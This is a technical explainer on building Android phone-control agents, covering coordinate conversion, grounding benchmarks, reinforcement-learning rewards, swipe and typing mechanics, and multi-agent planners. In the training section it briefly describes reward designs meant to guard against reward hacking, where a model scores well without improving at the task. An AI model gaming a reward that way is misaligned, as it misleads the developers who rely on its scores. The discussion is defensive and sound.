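Claude appears twice because the convention depends on the prompt as well as the model. The convention can also change between versions of one model. *MedSPOT* (2026), a grounding test on medical software, lists Qwen2.5-VL as using pixels and Qwen3-VL as using a scale of 0 to 1000. A developer who upgrades the model without updating the harness may therefore send every tap to the wrong place.

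Suppose the model wants to tap Add on the list of alarms and outputs (512, 873) on the 0 to 1000 scale. On a screen 1080 pixels wide and 2400 high, the conversion is:

x = 512 / 1000 × 1080 = 552.96, rounded to 553

y = 873 / 1000 × 2400 = 2095.2, rounded to 2095

If Add is a round button 200 pixels across, centred on (540, 2160), a tap at (553, 2095) lands inside it. *CutVerse* (2026), a benchmark for media-editing software, divides Qwen3-VL's coordinates by 999 instead of 1000. That would move this tap down two pixels, which makes no practical difference.

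Reading the pair as pixels makes a large difference. The tap then lands at (512, 873), only 41 pixels too far left but 1,222 pixels too high, which is more than half the height of the screen. It falls among the saved alarms and may open one of them for editing. The harness might log the step like this:

```
step=1 target="Add button" reply=(512,873) sent="input tap 512 873" exit=0
```

The command ran without an error (exit code 0) because (512, 873) is a valid place to tap. With the right conversion, the logged command would be `input tap 553 2095`. Two warning signs are that the reply and the command contain the same numbers, and that no tap in the run has a y value above 1000, even when the target is at the bottom of the screen. Because 1000 is close to the screen width of 1080, the taps look about right horizontally, so a developer can easily mistake the bug for poor aim by the model.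 Drawing each sent point on the saved screenshot makes the cause much easier to see.

The opposite mistake is easier to catch. If the model outputs the pixel pair (900, 2160) and the harness reads it on a 0 to 1000 scale, the tap goes to y = 5184, far off the screen, and a range check can reject it. Forgetting to scale up from a resized image is harder to detect. The pair (588, 1410) from the table is a valid point on the full screen, so it passes the range check, but it is 750 pixels above the centre of Save.

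A harness that infers the coordinate scale from the size of the numbers can click in the wrong place. The desktop tool in *OpenGCUA* (2026) uses coordinates from 0 to 1000, but treats a pair as pixels if either number exceeds 1000 and as fractions of the screen if neither exceeds 1. A click meant for (1, 1) in the top left corner therefore lands in the bottom right, with no error message.

Instructions in the prompt don't reliably solve the problem either. In *PointerBench*, Sacco, Pandey and colleagues (2026) told every general-purpose model to answer in the pixels of a 1024 × 768 image. Gemini 3.7 Flash and Qwen3.8 Max mostly answered on a 0 to 1000 scale anyway and scored 3.1% and 2.8%. When the researchers converted the answers to pixels, the scores rose to 78.1% and 55.4%. It is safer to let the model use the convention it learned in training and convert the coordinates in the harness.

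The format in which a model gives coordinates can matter as much as their scale. In *Harness Tax for GUI Agents* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2026), Qwen3.8 Flash Next averaged 81.64 points out of 100 on 55 desktop tasks when it used a single tool with coordinates from 0 to 999, but only 28.90 when it used a separate function for each action and coordinates in pixels. Kimi K3, by contrast, scored 87.66 with the pixel functions and 32.72 with the single tool. The two interfaces differed in more than scale, so scale alone may not explain the gap.

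Punctuation caused some of the failures. The pixel functions required a plain integer for each coordinate, but in one task Qwen3.8 Flash Next supplied `x=[780], y=[126]`. The harness repeated the request without explaining the problem, and the attempt ended after three invalid replies and no clicks. When the researchers had the harness return an error message, the model corrected 98.7% of its invalid replies within three tries. Error messages don't help with conversion bugs, because a well-formed point on the wrong scale doesn't trigger one.

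### How models learn to point

Training usually starts with supervised examples, each with a screenshot, an instruction and the correct answer written as text. The model is adjusted to make that answer more likely. Zhang and colleagues used 12 million samples in the first stage of training AgentCPM-GUI, about half of them from general image and text tasks. Shi and colleagues used 4.48 million samples for BiGrounder, and also trained it on the reverse task of describing the element at a given point.

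Many of the available training examples are flawed. Chen and colleagues checked 1,909 instructions from three popular datasets by hand and found problems in 23.3%, such as instructions that matched several elements on the screen or none. The same model pointed more accurately when trained on a cleaned version of the data than on the original.

Supervised training teaches the model to reproduce one particular answer, even though any point inside the button would do. A second stage, reinforcement learning, rewards the result instead. The model produces several answers to the same instruction, and a program gives each one a reward r, typically 1 for a point inside the target's box and 0 for a point outside it. A common method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), then compares each reward with the others in the group:

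A(i) = (r(i) − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

If one of four answers hits the target, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. The hit gets A = 1.73 and each miss gets −0.58, so training makes answers like the hit more likely and those like the misses less likely. If all four hit or all four miss, every A is zero and the model learns nothing from the example. Shi and colleagues therefore kept only examples on which their model hit the target one to three times in four tries.

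Researchers adjust the reward to discourage particular faults. AgentCPM-GUI got −1 for an answer in the wrong format, a lower score than for a miss. BiGrounder got 0.1 for the right type of action and another 0.9 for a hit. A hit-or-miss reward is the same at the edge of a button as at its centre, so *GUI-G²* (2025) uses a bell-shaped reward that is highest at the centre. The reward for GUI-G1, a 2025 model, combines hits, the overlap between the predicted and true boxes, and the size of the element. Shi and colleagues describe this as a guard against reward hacking, in which a model scores well without getting better at the task.

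Writing out free-form reasoning before pointing often makes a model less accurate. Chen and colleagues confirmed this in their own training, and got better results by teaching the model to restate the instruction first, for example turning "close the file manager" into "click the red X". So a prompt that asks for long reasoning may help an agent choose its next action but make its taps less accurate.

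### How accurate current models are

Grounding benchmarks use the same rule as the basic reward. The model scores a hit if its point falls inside the box a person has drawn around the correct element in the screenshot. According to *Learning from Reliable Negatives* (2026), ScreenSpot-V2 has 1,272 instructions for phone, desktop and web screens, while ScreenSpot-Pro has 1,581 from 23 professional applications on high-resolution desktop screens. ScreenSpot-Pro contains no phone apps, but it shows how well a model locates small targets.

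Yu, Fan and colleagues (2026) ran many models on both tests in *GroundAnything*. The table adds two ScreenSpot-V2 results from *GUI-Lens* (2026), a method that has a general model look at progressively smaller crops of the screen.

| Model | Phone text | Phone icons | ScreenSpot-V2 overall | ScreenSpot-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.6% | 24.2% | 20.1% | – |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 98.3% | 82.9% | 87.3% | 26.6% |
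| Qwen3-VL-8B | 98.6% | 89.6% | 93.7% | 56.9% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 97.9% | 90.5% | 94.5% | 58.8% |
| GroundAnything (4B) | 98.6% | 91.0% | 95.6% | 76.0% |
| GPT-5.5 with GUI-Lens | 98.3% | 94.8% | 96.8% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 99.0% | 95.3% | 97.9% | 93.2% |

Models now find almost every text target on the phone screens, and most of the remaining phone errors involve icons. Small open models trained for this task score nearly as well as the best commercial models on ScreenSpot-V2, but not on ScreenSpot-Pro, where the targets are tiny. Size alone does not guarantee a high score. Qwen3.7-Max, with more than a trillion parameters, scored only 81.1% on ScreenSpot-V2, partly because the scoring program could not parse 13.2% of its answers.

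*GlassGround* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) is a newer test that uses only phones, with 3,250 instructions for screens from 102 iPhone and Android apps. It mainly studies smart glasses that view a phone through a camera, but it also tests every model on ordinary screenshots, where ten open models averaged 94.8%. On a smaller sample of 500, Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 97.2% and GPT-6 Luna 95.8%. If errors were independent and the agent never corrected one, ten taps in a row would all hit about 59% of the time for the average open model and 75% for Claude Sonnet 5.5.

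The scores show that a current model can usually write its own coordinates, which removes the main reason for a separate grounding model. The scores are less useful for choosing between two good models. In *Right Click, Wrong Box*, Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026) found a median gap of 1.15 points across 29 recent papers between a new model and the best earlier one of its size. Repeating the training with a different random seed moved ScreenSpot-V2 accuracy by up to 2.6 points.

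The box rule also rejects some clicks that would have worked, such as a click on a second link to the same page. In a sample of rejected clicks on ScreenSpot-V2, Yuan and colleagues found that 14.4% of those on web pages would have worked, but only 1.0% of those on phone screens. The phone scores are therefore a fair measure of whether a tap would work.

Most of these targets are ordinary buttons and labels. Putting a cursor at an exact place in text is much harder. *PointerBench* tests this on desktop documents, and no leading general-purpose model succeeded more than half the time when the cursor had to go immediately before, after or between words. A phone agent that has to correct one word in the middle of a message faces a similar problem, and it may do better to retype the whole message.

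### Why small targets are hard

A simple invented example illustrates the effect of button size. Suppose the model aims at the centre of a square button, and its horizontal and vertical errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 40 pixels. If the button's sides are w pixels long, a tap hits when both errors are smaller than w/2.

For a 126-pixel button, each error must stay within 63 pixels, or 1.575 standard deviations. That happens 88.5% of the time on each axis:

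0.885 × 0.885 = 0.78

For a 63-pixel button, the limit is 31.5 pixels, or 0.7875 standard deviations, which happens 56.9% of the time on each axis:

0.569 × 0.569 = 0.32

Halving the button's width and height cuts the hit rate from 78% to 32%. The larger size matches Android's recommended minimum width for touch targets, 48 density-independent pixels, which is 126 physical pixels on a phone with 420 pixels per inch. To hit the smaller button 78% of the time, the model would have to halve its error from 40 pixels to 20.

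Misses can also do harm, because small buttons often sit side by side. In an email app, for example, Delete may be next to Archive. In a row of 126-pixel icons with no gaps, a model with this error would press a neighbouring icon about 10% of the time.

Shrinking the screenshot has much the same effect as shrinking the button. If a screenshot is shrunk from 2400 to 1568 pixels high, an error of 20 pixels on it becomes an error of about 31 pixels on the phone. When Wang and colleagues shrank the targets in their GlassGround screenshots to the scale of a headset camera's view, the average accuracy of the ten open models fell from 94.8% to 85.4%.

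The researchers recovered most of that by cropping the image around the model's first guess, enlarging the crop and asking the model to find the target again, which raised the average to 92.2%. This takes at most one more model call, and the harness must add the crop's offset when it converts the new point back to the full screen. A developer could reserve the second call for small or crowded targets. The second call won't help if the first guess is so far off that the crop leaves out the target.

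### Targets that aren't there

ScreenSpot-style scores come from screens where the target exists. In real use, the planner may request a button that is on another page or hidden behind a dialog. *Exposing and Evaluating Hallucinations for GUI Grounding* describes models that return plausible coordinates for elements that don't exist, and models that mistake a similar-looking element for the target. A grounding model that must always return a point cannot report that the target is missing, so the prompt should allow "not found" as an answer.

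Models also tend to be overconfident. *HyperClick* (Zhang, 2025) trains the model to give a confidence along with each point, so that the confidence better matches how often it is right. *SafeGround* works with an existing model by sampling several answers to the same instruction and measuring how widely the points are scattered. If five answers all fall within one button, the harness can tap it. If they are spread over three buttons, it can zoom in, get a better description from the planner or check with the user. The extra calls would be wasteful on every tap, but they are worthwhile when a mistake could mean approving the wrong payment. Agreement doesn't guarantee a correct answer, though, since a model can choose the same wrong button five times.

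## Carrying out taps, swipes and typing

To carry out a tap, the harness needs only a point on the screen. A swipe also needs an end point and a duration, and typing needs a text field that is ready for input. The harness turns each action into input events, the messages an Android app receives when a finger lands, moves or lifts, or when someone presses a key.

### What the agent may do

Google's computer-use tool for its Gemini models has a typical action space for phones. Google released the mobile version on 24 June 2026 as a preview for Gemini 3.5 Flash (Tech Dev Notes, *Gemini API docs updates*, 2026), and now recommends Gemini 3.8 Flash for it. In *Control an Android Phone with Gemini 3.5 Flash Computer Use*, Schmid (2026) published a short harness that carries out the actions through ADB. The table shows what that harness would send to a phone with a 1080 × 2400 screen.

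| Action | Parameters | Command run on the phone |
|---|---|---|
| click | x, y | `input tap 899 2160` |
| long_press | x, y, seconds (default 2) | `input swipe 540 900 540 900 2000` |
| drag_and_drop | Start point, end point | `input swipe 540 1800 540 600 300` |
| type | Text, whether to press Enter (default no) | `input text Gym%sbag` |
| press_key, go_back | Key name for press_key | `input keyevent 4` (Back) |
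| open_app | App name | `monkey`, a test tool that can launch an app |
| list_apps | None | `pm list packages -3` |
| wait | Seconds (default 1) | None; the harness pauses |
| take_screenshot | None | `screencap -p` |

Coordinates run from 0 to 999. Each action can include an "intent", a short note of the model's reason for it. The model ends the task by replying in plain text without requesting another action, as there is no "finish" action.

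Some agents have fewer actions. Loadmill's *Mobile Computer-Using Agent* describes one with six: click, scroll, type, keypress, wait and drag. To open the clock from the home screen, such an agent might have to swipe up to the list of apps, scroll through it and tap the icon, with a model call for each step. An agent with an open_app action needs one call and can't tap the wrong icon.

To open an app directly, the harness has to identify which app the model means. The code in *Controlling Android with Gemini 3.7 Flash and 150 lines of Python* (Schmid, 2026) passes the name straight to a command that expects a package name, so `com.example.clock` works but "Clock" doesn't. Its `list_apps` action returns only apps that the user has installed, so a preinstalled clock won't be on the list. In one recorded run, the model opened Chrome as `com.android.chrome` without listing the apps first. A model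 is less likely to give the right package name for an obscure app, and then it has to find the icon instead.

### From a command to a touch

Android's code for these commands, as it appears in OmniROM's *Accelerate input commands execution*, is simple. A tap is a finger-down event followed immediately by a finger-up event at the same point. A swipe puts a series of move events between the two. If it goes from (x1, y1) to (x2, y2) in T milliseconds, the finger's position after t milliseconds is:

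x(t) = x1 + (t / T) × (x2 − x1)

y(t) = y1 + (t / T) × (y2 − y1)

So the finger moves in a straight line at a constant speed, and T defaults to 300 unless the harness sets it. A long press is a swipe that starts and ends at the same point. Older versions of Android sent the move events as fast as they could, unlike a real touch. Chiba limited them to 120 a second in *Inject swipe events with fixed frequency*.

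ADB is one of several ways to send input, and they require different access.

| Channel | What it needs | What it offers |
|---|---|---|
| ADB | Debugging switched on and a computer the owner has approved | Taps, one-finger swipes, keys and simple text |
| Accessibility service | An app on the phone that the owner has enabled in the accessibility settings | Gestures with one or more fingers, and direct actions on elements |
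| Virtual display | ADB or system privileges | Input to an app that is not on the visible screen |
| iPhone test tools | Usually a Mac, Apple's developer tools and a test program on the phone | Taps, swipes and typing through Apple's testing framework |

An accessibility service can run on the phone without a computer. According to Android Developers' *GestureDescription*, the service must declare that it can perform gestures, and it builds each gesture from one or more strokes, each the path of one finger. A comment in e Foundation's copy of the Android source code says that many apps don't properly handle a service's request to click an element, and suggests sending a tap if the click fails.

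A virtual display lets the agent use an app while the owner uses the phone for something else. The `input` command accepts a display number for this purpose. *Ask Gemini to handle your multi-step tasks in select Android apps* describes Google's assistant doing something similar on the Pixel 10 and Galaxy S26. The harness has to capture the same display that it sends input to, or the screenshots won't show what the agent does.

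An ordinary iPhone app can't tap inside another app, and iOS has no equivalent of an Android accessibility service that the owner could enable to allow it. Schmid suggests Apple's simctl tool for simulated iPhones and Appium or go-ios for real ones. The model's actions stay the same, but the developer has to replace the code that carries them out. These tools are made for developers and testers, so they are a poor basis for an app that ordinary iPhone owners could install.

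### Direction, distance and speed

A person swipes up to see what is further down a list, so "scroll down" and "swipe up" mean the same thing. Google's browser and desktop tools have a scroll action, but its mobile tool does not. Schmid's harness includes one anyway, but for "down" it moves the finger down, which scrolls the list the wrong way. If the model used it to look further down a list, the next screenshot would show earlier entries. If the list was already at the top, the screenshot would show no change or the spinning circle of a refresh.

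Where a swipe starts determines what it moves. A swipe that starts on a row of icons may move only that row, while the same swipe a little lower moves the whole page. On phones with gesture navigation, a swipe from the left or right edge goes back, and one from the bottom edge goes to the home screen. If the next screenshot shows the previous page or the home screen, the swipe probably started too close to an edge.

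How far the content moves depends on speed as well as distance. While the finger is down, a list follows it, so 1,200 pixels of finger movement shifts the list by about 1,200 pixels. This is a drag. If the finger is still moving fast enough when it lifts, Android starts a fling, and the list keeps moving under its own momentum. Android Developers documents the minimum velocity for a fling as a setting that apps can read. The same 1,200 pixels can produce very different speeds:

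in 300 ms: 1200 / 0.3 = 4,000 pixels per second

in 1,500 ms: 1200 / 1.5 = 800 pixels per second

The faster swipe can carry the list past entries that never appear in any screenshot, and the model may conclude that the one it wants doesn't exist. The sign is that two consecutive screenshots have no entries in common. Even the slower swipe may end in a small fling, because ADB keeps the finger at full speed until it lifts. A harness can avoid that by sending the events separately and pausing before the last one:

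```
adb shell input motionevent DOWN 540 1800
adb shell input motionevent MOVE 540 1500
adb shell input motionevent MOVE 540 1200
sleep 0.2
adb shell input motionevent UP 540 1200
```

Dragging a slider requires an exact start and end point, but speed hardly matters. Suppose a brightness slider runs from x = 100 to x = 980 and is set to 20%. The handle is at 100 + 0.2 × 880 = 276, and 70% is at 100 + 0.7 × 880 = 716, so the swipe should go from 276 to 716. If it misses the handle, the next screenshot may show that the page has scrolled and the brightness hasn't changed. Many sliders also jump to wherever the user taps, which is simpler than dragging.

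A picker, such as a wheel of minutes, reacts to the speed of a swipe. If its rows are 120 pixels high, a slow drag of 600 pixels moves it five rows, from 00 to 05, but a fling of the same length might take it to 17. Typing the number is safer if the picker allows it.

Moving an icon on the home screen requires a long press to pick it up. Cornet's *Add support for drag and drop in input command* gave Android a separate command for this, `input draganddrop`, which holds the finger still before moving it. In the later code that OmniROM published, the command's duration includes the hold, and the default of 300 ms usually runs out before the hold is over. The finger then lifts at the end point without any move events, and the icon may stay where it was. A duration of 1,500 ms leaves time for the movement.

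Schmid's harness carries out drag_and_drop as a 300 ms swipe with no hold. That works for scrolling, which the model has to do with drag_and_drop because the mobile tool has no other action for it. But when the model tries to move an icon, the swipe may turn the page of the home screen instead. Adding a hold would let the model move icons but break scrolling. Google lets developers add their own actions, so the cleanest solution is to add a separate swipe action with a start, an end and a duration, and keep drag_and_drop for moving items.

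### SwipeGen: training a model to swipe

Even with a good harness, the model must choose sensible values for a swipe. Wang, Su and colleagues (2026) argue in *SwipeGen* that models do this badly because developers have trained them mostly to find one point on one element. Swipes made up 2.0% to 21.4% of the actions in five datasets they examined, and none of the datasets recorded how long a swipe took. In one example, Qwen2.5-VL had to raise the exposure in Lightroom by 0.20, but it started the swipe in the wrong place and missed the slider.

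SwipeGen produces training examples by trying out swipes in real apps:

1. It explores an app by tapping through its screens.
2. It finds sliders and lists in the element tree, and a small multimodal model looks for other scrollable areas in the screenshot.
3. It tries swipes in different directions. In scrollable areas it tries both a fast swipe (150 ms) and a slow one (500 ms).
4. It compares the target area before and after each swipe, and keeps the swipe only if enough pixels changed.
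5. A model writes an instruction to match the swipe, such as "Swipe up on the main feed to view more content."

In three apps, the pixel check reduced 175 swipes to 128. Each finished example took about two minutes to produce.

The researchers used 927 of these swipes and 579 taps, from 43 popular apps, to train Qwen2.5-VL-3B by reinforcement learning. The reward for a swipe gave 0.45 for the start point, 0.35 for the direction and 0.10 each for the end point and the duration. They called the trained model GUISwiper and tested it on SwipeBench, a set of 382 swipes from 16 newly released apps.

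| Model | Swipes correct on SwipeBench | Tasks completed on AndroidWorld |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL (3B) | 24.87% | – |
| GUI-Owl (2B) | 30.37% | 73.30% |
| Qwen3-VL (2B) | 39.79% | 36.40% |
| MAI-UI (2B) | 48.95% | 49.10% |
| UI-TARS (2B) | 52.09% | – |
| GUISwiper (3B) | 61.25% | 40.52% |

The improvement over Qwen2.5-VL is large, but the test favours GUISwiper. SwipeBench compares a model's swipe with the recorded one and doesn't check whether it would have worked. The start point, for instance, must be within 220 units of the recorded one on a scale of 0 to 1000, so a model could lose marks for a swipe that would have scrolled the list. GUISwiper, unlike the other models, was trained with these criteria and the same kind of data. The comparison also includes only small models.

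The AndroidWorld results show that swiping is only part of what a phone agent needs. Of the four models scored on both SwipeBench and AndroidWorld, GUI-Owl did worst on SwipeBench and best on AndroidWorld's whole tasks, though it ran with extra components around the model. Without an AndroidWorld score for the original Qwen2.5-VL-3B, we can't tell how many more tasks the swipe training helped it complete.

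GUISwiper started the swipe in the wrong area in 69% of its failures, misjudged the distance in 25%, and got the direction wrong in 6%. A harness could reduce the wrong-area errors by having the model name the list to scroll, then using the element tree to place the swipe well inside that list.

### Gestures with no visible cue

Some gestures have no button or label to suggest them. In Gmail, swiping sideways on a message archives it. In the same area of YouTube's player, a tap shows the controls, a double tap skips forward or back, and a long press plays the video at double speed.

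In *GhostUI*, Kweon, Lee and colleagues (2026) collected 1,970 such hidden interactions from 81 popular Android apps. Their program tried six kinds of gesture on the elements of each app's main screens, and the researchers checked 8,312 results by hand. About 24% were valid and had no visible cue. Of these, 30.3% were taps, 26.0% were swipes and 19.3% were long presses. The rest were double taps, pinches and vertical scrolls.

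GPT-4o received a screenshot, a simplified element tree, a description of the task and notes on how apps use each gesture. It chose the right kind of gesture 51.1% of the time. When a double tap was needed, it never chose one, and it answered "tap" in 91% of those cases. After training on 56 of the 81 apps, it reached 65.6% on the other 25. Its accuracy rose from 40% to 75% for long presses and from 0% to 36% for double taps. GPT-4o is an old model, so newer ones may choose these gestures more accurately.

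Before this training, removing the element tree hardly affected GPT-4o's choice of gesture, but it cut the overlap between the predicted and true areas from 36.0% to 3.4%. This is partly because the true areas came from the tree and often include empty space around the text or picture. A gesture in the middle of a much smaller predicted area might still work, so the drop overstates the practical loss.

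Even a model that knows the right gesture needs a way to request it. Kweon and colleagues found no support for double taps or pinches in any of the mobile agents they compared, and Google's mobile tool has neither. Two ordinary tap actions won't do, because the model call between them takes too long. Android Developers' *ViewConfiguration* lists both a minimum and a maximum time between the taps, so the harness should send them together with a short pause:

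```
adb shell "input tap 540 900; sleep 0.1; input tap 540 900"
```

If the harness double-taps too slowly in YouTube, the next screenshot may show the playback controls while the video continues without skipping. If a long press is too short, the item opens instead of its menu. The `input` command can't perform a two-finger pinch, so the harness needs an accessibility service or a testing tool such as Appium.

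Hidden gestures can also cause accidents. If an agent tries to scroll through an inbox but swipes sideways, it may archive a message. The next screenshot will show one fewer message and perhaps an Undo button, which disappears after a few seconds.

### Typing into the right field

The typing action in Google's older computer-use model included the field's position and cleared the field by default. The current action has no position, so the model has to tap a field first to give it focus, which makes it ready for input. Google's example code for browsers still deletes the old text before typing, but Schmid's Android code doesn't.

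The `input text` command uses a map of a virtual keyboard to convert each character into key presses. It fails on Chinese text, Arabic text and emoji because the map has no keys for them. A harness can instead paste the text, set the field's text through an accessibility service or install a keyboard app that accepts text from the harness. Android Developers advises text editor developers to test Chinese, Japanese, Korean and right-to-left languages specifically, because these languages may have different input requirements. An agent should likewise check the field after typing in any of these languages.

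Punctuation can also cause trouble. Schmid's code replaces spaces with `%s`, as the command requires, but doesn't put the text in quotation marks. The phone's command shell treats an ampersand as the end of a command, so "Tom & Jerry" becomes "Tom". A semicolon is worse because the shell may run whatever follows it as a new command. The harness should quote all text before sending it.

| Fault | What the next screenshot shows | Remedy |
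|---|---|---|
| The tap missed the field | The field is empty and the keyboard is usually closed | Tap the field again, then type |
| The field already held text | Old and new text together, such as "AlarmGym bag" | Select all and delete before typing |
| The keyboard covers the Save button | An extra letter in the field after the tap on Save | Close the keyboard and take a new screenshot |
| The keyboard map lacks a character | The text is missing | Paste it or set it through an accessibility service |
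| The text contains an unquoted ampersand | The text stops before the ampersand | Quote the text |

Pressing Back closes the keyboard, but pressing it again may leave the page and lose what the agent has typed. Schmid and Google DeepMind both instructed their models to use the type action instead of tapping keys on the on-screen keyboard, which saves many steps. When Schmid's agent played Wordle, a word game with its own on-screen keyboard, it entered CRANE with five taps and then pressed Enter.

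### Waiting for the screen to settle

An ADB command can finish before the app has responded. Schmid's harness takes its screenshot immediately afterwards, so the image may show the old screen or a half-finished animation. The model may then repeat an action that had already worked. In a shopping app, a second tap on the plus button orders two of an item, and the mistake appears only in the next screenshot.

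The simplest remedy is a fixed pause, such as the three seconds in AndroidLab. Google's browser example waits up to five seconds for the page to load and then one more second. A fixed pause wastes time on fast screens and can still be too short for a slow connection. Comparing screenshots adapts better:

```
before = capture the screen
execute(action)
wait up to 1 second for the screen to differ from before
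wait up to 5 more seconds for two captures in a row to match
send the last capture to the model
```

Without the first wait, a screen that hasn't started to change could be mistaken for one that has finished. The time limits keep the agent from waiting indefinitely on a screen that never settles, such as a playing video. The comparison should tolerate small differences, such as a blinking cursor or a new minute on the clock. A small loading symbol may fall within the same tolerance, so the model still needs the wait action for pages that look still but haven't finished loading.

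The harness can also report the result of the comparison to the model. Schmid's code returns "status: ok" whenever the ADB command runs without an error, even if the tap hit an empty part of the screen. "No visible change after 1 second" would be more useful. A tap on Save can work without changing the screen, though, so the model should look for other evidence of whether the action worked before it tries again.

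## Deciding the next step and knowing when to stop

Even a harness that taps and types reliably depends on the model to choose the right action. The model also has to recognise when the task is complete, when it is impossible, and when only the user can supply the missing information.

### From a goal to one action

A model retains nothing between requests, so the harness has to put everything the next decision depends on into each prompt. *SecAgent* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2026) includes the complete prompt of a small phone agent from Alibaba. The fixed part lists the actions, gives the screen's resolution and sets the format of the reply. Each prompt also contains the user's instruction, an updated summary of progress, the previous screenshot and action, and the current screenshot.

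For an agent setting an alarm, a prompt on the same plan might look like this at the third step:

```
Goal:             set an alarm for 6:00 PM
Actions:          tap(x, y), swipe(x1, y1, x2, y2), type(text), back(),
                  wait(seconds), ask(question), finish(success or failure)
Coordinates:      0 to 1000 across and down
Summary so far:   1. Tapped + below the list of cities. It opened a
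                  city search, not a new alarm.
Previous action:  back()
Images:           previous screenshot, current screenshot
Reply with:       updated summary, then reasoning, then one action
```

The order of the reply matters because each word a model writes depends on the words before it. The model first compares the two screenshots and records what the last action did, then reasons about what to do next, and finally writes the action. If the action came first, the reasoning could only justify a choice the model had already made. SecAgent's prompt also includes a warning that earlier actions may have been wrong, so the model shouldn't assume that a tap on Save worked.

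Written reasoning helps modestly. When Xie and colleagues removed it, the share of recorded tasks in which the model got every step right fell from 72.8% to 68.9%. A sentence or two is usually enough for a tap, especially since long reasoning can make a model point less accurately.

For longer tasks, the model can first split the goal into sub-goals. For the alarm, these could be "the alarms page is open", "the new alarm reads 6:00 PM" and "the list shows the alarm switched on". Describing screen states is safer than listing taps, because the model plans before it has seen most of the app. A plan that begins "tap the plus button" fails if that button does something else.

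### One alarm in an unfamiliar app

The run below is an invented example, not a recording of a real agent. The time is 2:05 PM, and the goal is to set an alarm for 6:00 PM in at most ten steps. The model has not seen this clock app before, and the app opens on a list of cities instead of alarms.

| Step | Screen | Reasoning | Action | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cities with their local times, a + button, and four unlabelled icons along the bottom | The + button should create an alarm. | Tap + | A city search opens |
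| 2 | An empty box marked "Search for a city" | This + adds a city, so the first page wasn't for alarms. | Back | The cities return |
| 3 | The same list of cities | The bell at the bottom left probably opens the alarms. | Tap the bell | The Alarms page opens |
| 4 | One alarm, 7:00 AM, switched off, and a + button | The user wants a new alarm, and this + is on the right page. | Tap + | A new alarm opens, set to 7:00 AM |
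| 5 | An hour box, a minute box, AM and PM buttons, and Save | The minutes are right, but the hour should be 6. | Tap the hour box | A keypad opens with the 7 highlighted |
| 6 | The highlighted 7 | Typing will replace it. | Type 6 | The alarm reads 6:00 AM |
| 7 | 6:00, with AM selected | The user asked for PM. | Tap PM | The alarm reads 6:00 PM |
| 8 | 6:00 PM, with Save above the keypad | The time matches the goal, but the app hasn't saved it yet. | Tap Save | The Alarms page returns |
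| 9 | 6:00 PM, switched on, with "Rings in 3 h 55 min" | The list shows the right alarm, and it is on. | Finish, success | The harness stops |

The mistake at step 1 wasted two steps. A + button creates an alarm in many clock apps, so the guess was reasonable, but the next screenshot showed that it was wrong.

At step 3, the screen is the same as at step 1. A model given only the goal and the screenshot would have no basis for choosing a different action and could alternate between + and Back until the budget ran out. The summary prevents this by recording what the + button did. A log of raw actions, such as "tap (500, 860), back", would be less useful because it doesn't identify the button or describe the page it opened.

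### One model or several

In that run, a single model planned the task, chose the actions and checked the results. A multi-agent system divides these jobs among separate model calls, each with its own prompt and sometimes its own model, to keep each prompt short and relevant. When plans, screen descriptions and error messages all accumulate in one long conversation, the model can overlook some of them.

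Favreau, Lo and colleagues (2026), in *Do Multi-Agents Dream of Electric Screens?*, describe Minitap, an open-source system built this way. Their first attempt, a single agent, completed 64% of AndroidWorld's 116 tasks. Minitap, which they presented in February 2026, completed all of them. These are its main parts:

| Part | Job |
|---|---|
| Planner | Splits the goal into ordered sub-goals, and writes a new plan if one fails |
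| Orchestrator | Tracks the sub-goals and decides whether to continue, replan or stop |
| Contextor | Collects the screenshot, the element tree, the name of the open app and the time |
| Cortex | Studies the screen and the history, then chooses actions or marks a sub-goal as complete |
| Executor | Turns the Cortex's decision into commands, which run one at a time |
| Summarizer | Removes old messages when the history grows too long |

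Ordinary code performs some of the most important checks. After the agent types, the code reads the field's contents from the element tree and returns them to the Cortex, which can then correct any mistake. In the single-agent version, 12 of the 42 failures involved text the agent wrongly assumed it had entered correctly. The code also cancels the remaining commands when one fails, so they don't run on the wrong screen.

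To measure what each feature contributed, the researchers removed them one at a time:

| Feature removed | Success rate | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|
| Division into several agents | 79% | 21 |
| Check of typed text | 85% | 15 |
| Running commands one at a time | 88% | 12 |
| Combined use of tree and screenshot | 89% | 11 |
| Review of past steps for loops and failed strategies | 91% | 9 |
| Notes kept throughout the task | 92% | 8 |
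| UIAutomator2 as the control tool (Maestro instead) | 95% | 5 |
| Instruction to copy text exactly | 97% | 3 |
| Screen recording | 98% | 2 |

The drops add up to 86 points, although only 36 points separate the full system from the original single agent. The features therefore overlap, and their contributions can't simply be added together. (The paper's abstract credits verified execution with 7 points, but the table gives 15 for the text check alone.)

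The researchers also replaced the model in one role at a time with the much smaller Qwen3-VL-8B. The system completed 11.2% of the tasks with the small model as the Cortex, 50.9% with it as the Orchestrator, and 57.8% with it as the Planner or the Contextor. The low score for the Cortex is convincing because choosing actions from the screen is the hardest job. The other drops are harder to interpret because those runs used Gemini 2.5 Pro as the Cortex, while the runs that reached 100% used the newer Gemini 3 Pro. Minitap's default setup has cheap models, including an 8-billion-parameter Contextor, in every role except the Cortex, and it still completed every task. It cost $1.07 per task, compared with $1.58 when Gemini 3 Pro filled every role.

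Minitap averaged 31 seconds per task, against 68 for single-agent baselines, even though it makes more model calls. Favreau and colleagues attribute the saving to fewer failed actions needing retries. Faster control software may also have helped, since they found that high-level automation frameworks added 0.6 to 1.4 seconds to each action. The comparison therefore doesn't show that dividing the work among agents was enough to save time.

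Minitap was the first system to reach 100% on AndroidWorld. Favreau and colleagues write that no earlier system had passed the human score of 80%, but their results table lists six that had. They acknowledge that the system needs a usable element tree and that other apps may be harder for it.

It is cheaper to have a large model plan and a small one check. In *EcoAgent*, Yi, Hu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o write a list of steps with an expected result for each. One small model, designed to run on the phone, carries out a step, and another compares the new screen with the expected result. GPT-4o is used again only if a step fails, to write a new plan. In the alarm run, the expected result of step 1 would have been "a new alarm opens", and the checker would have reported a failure when the screen showed a city search.

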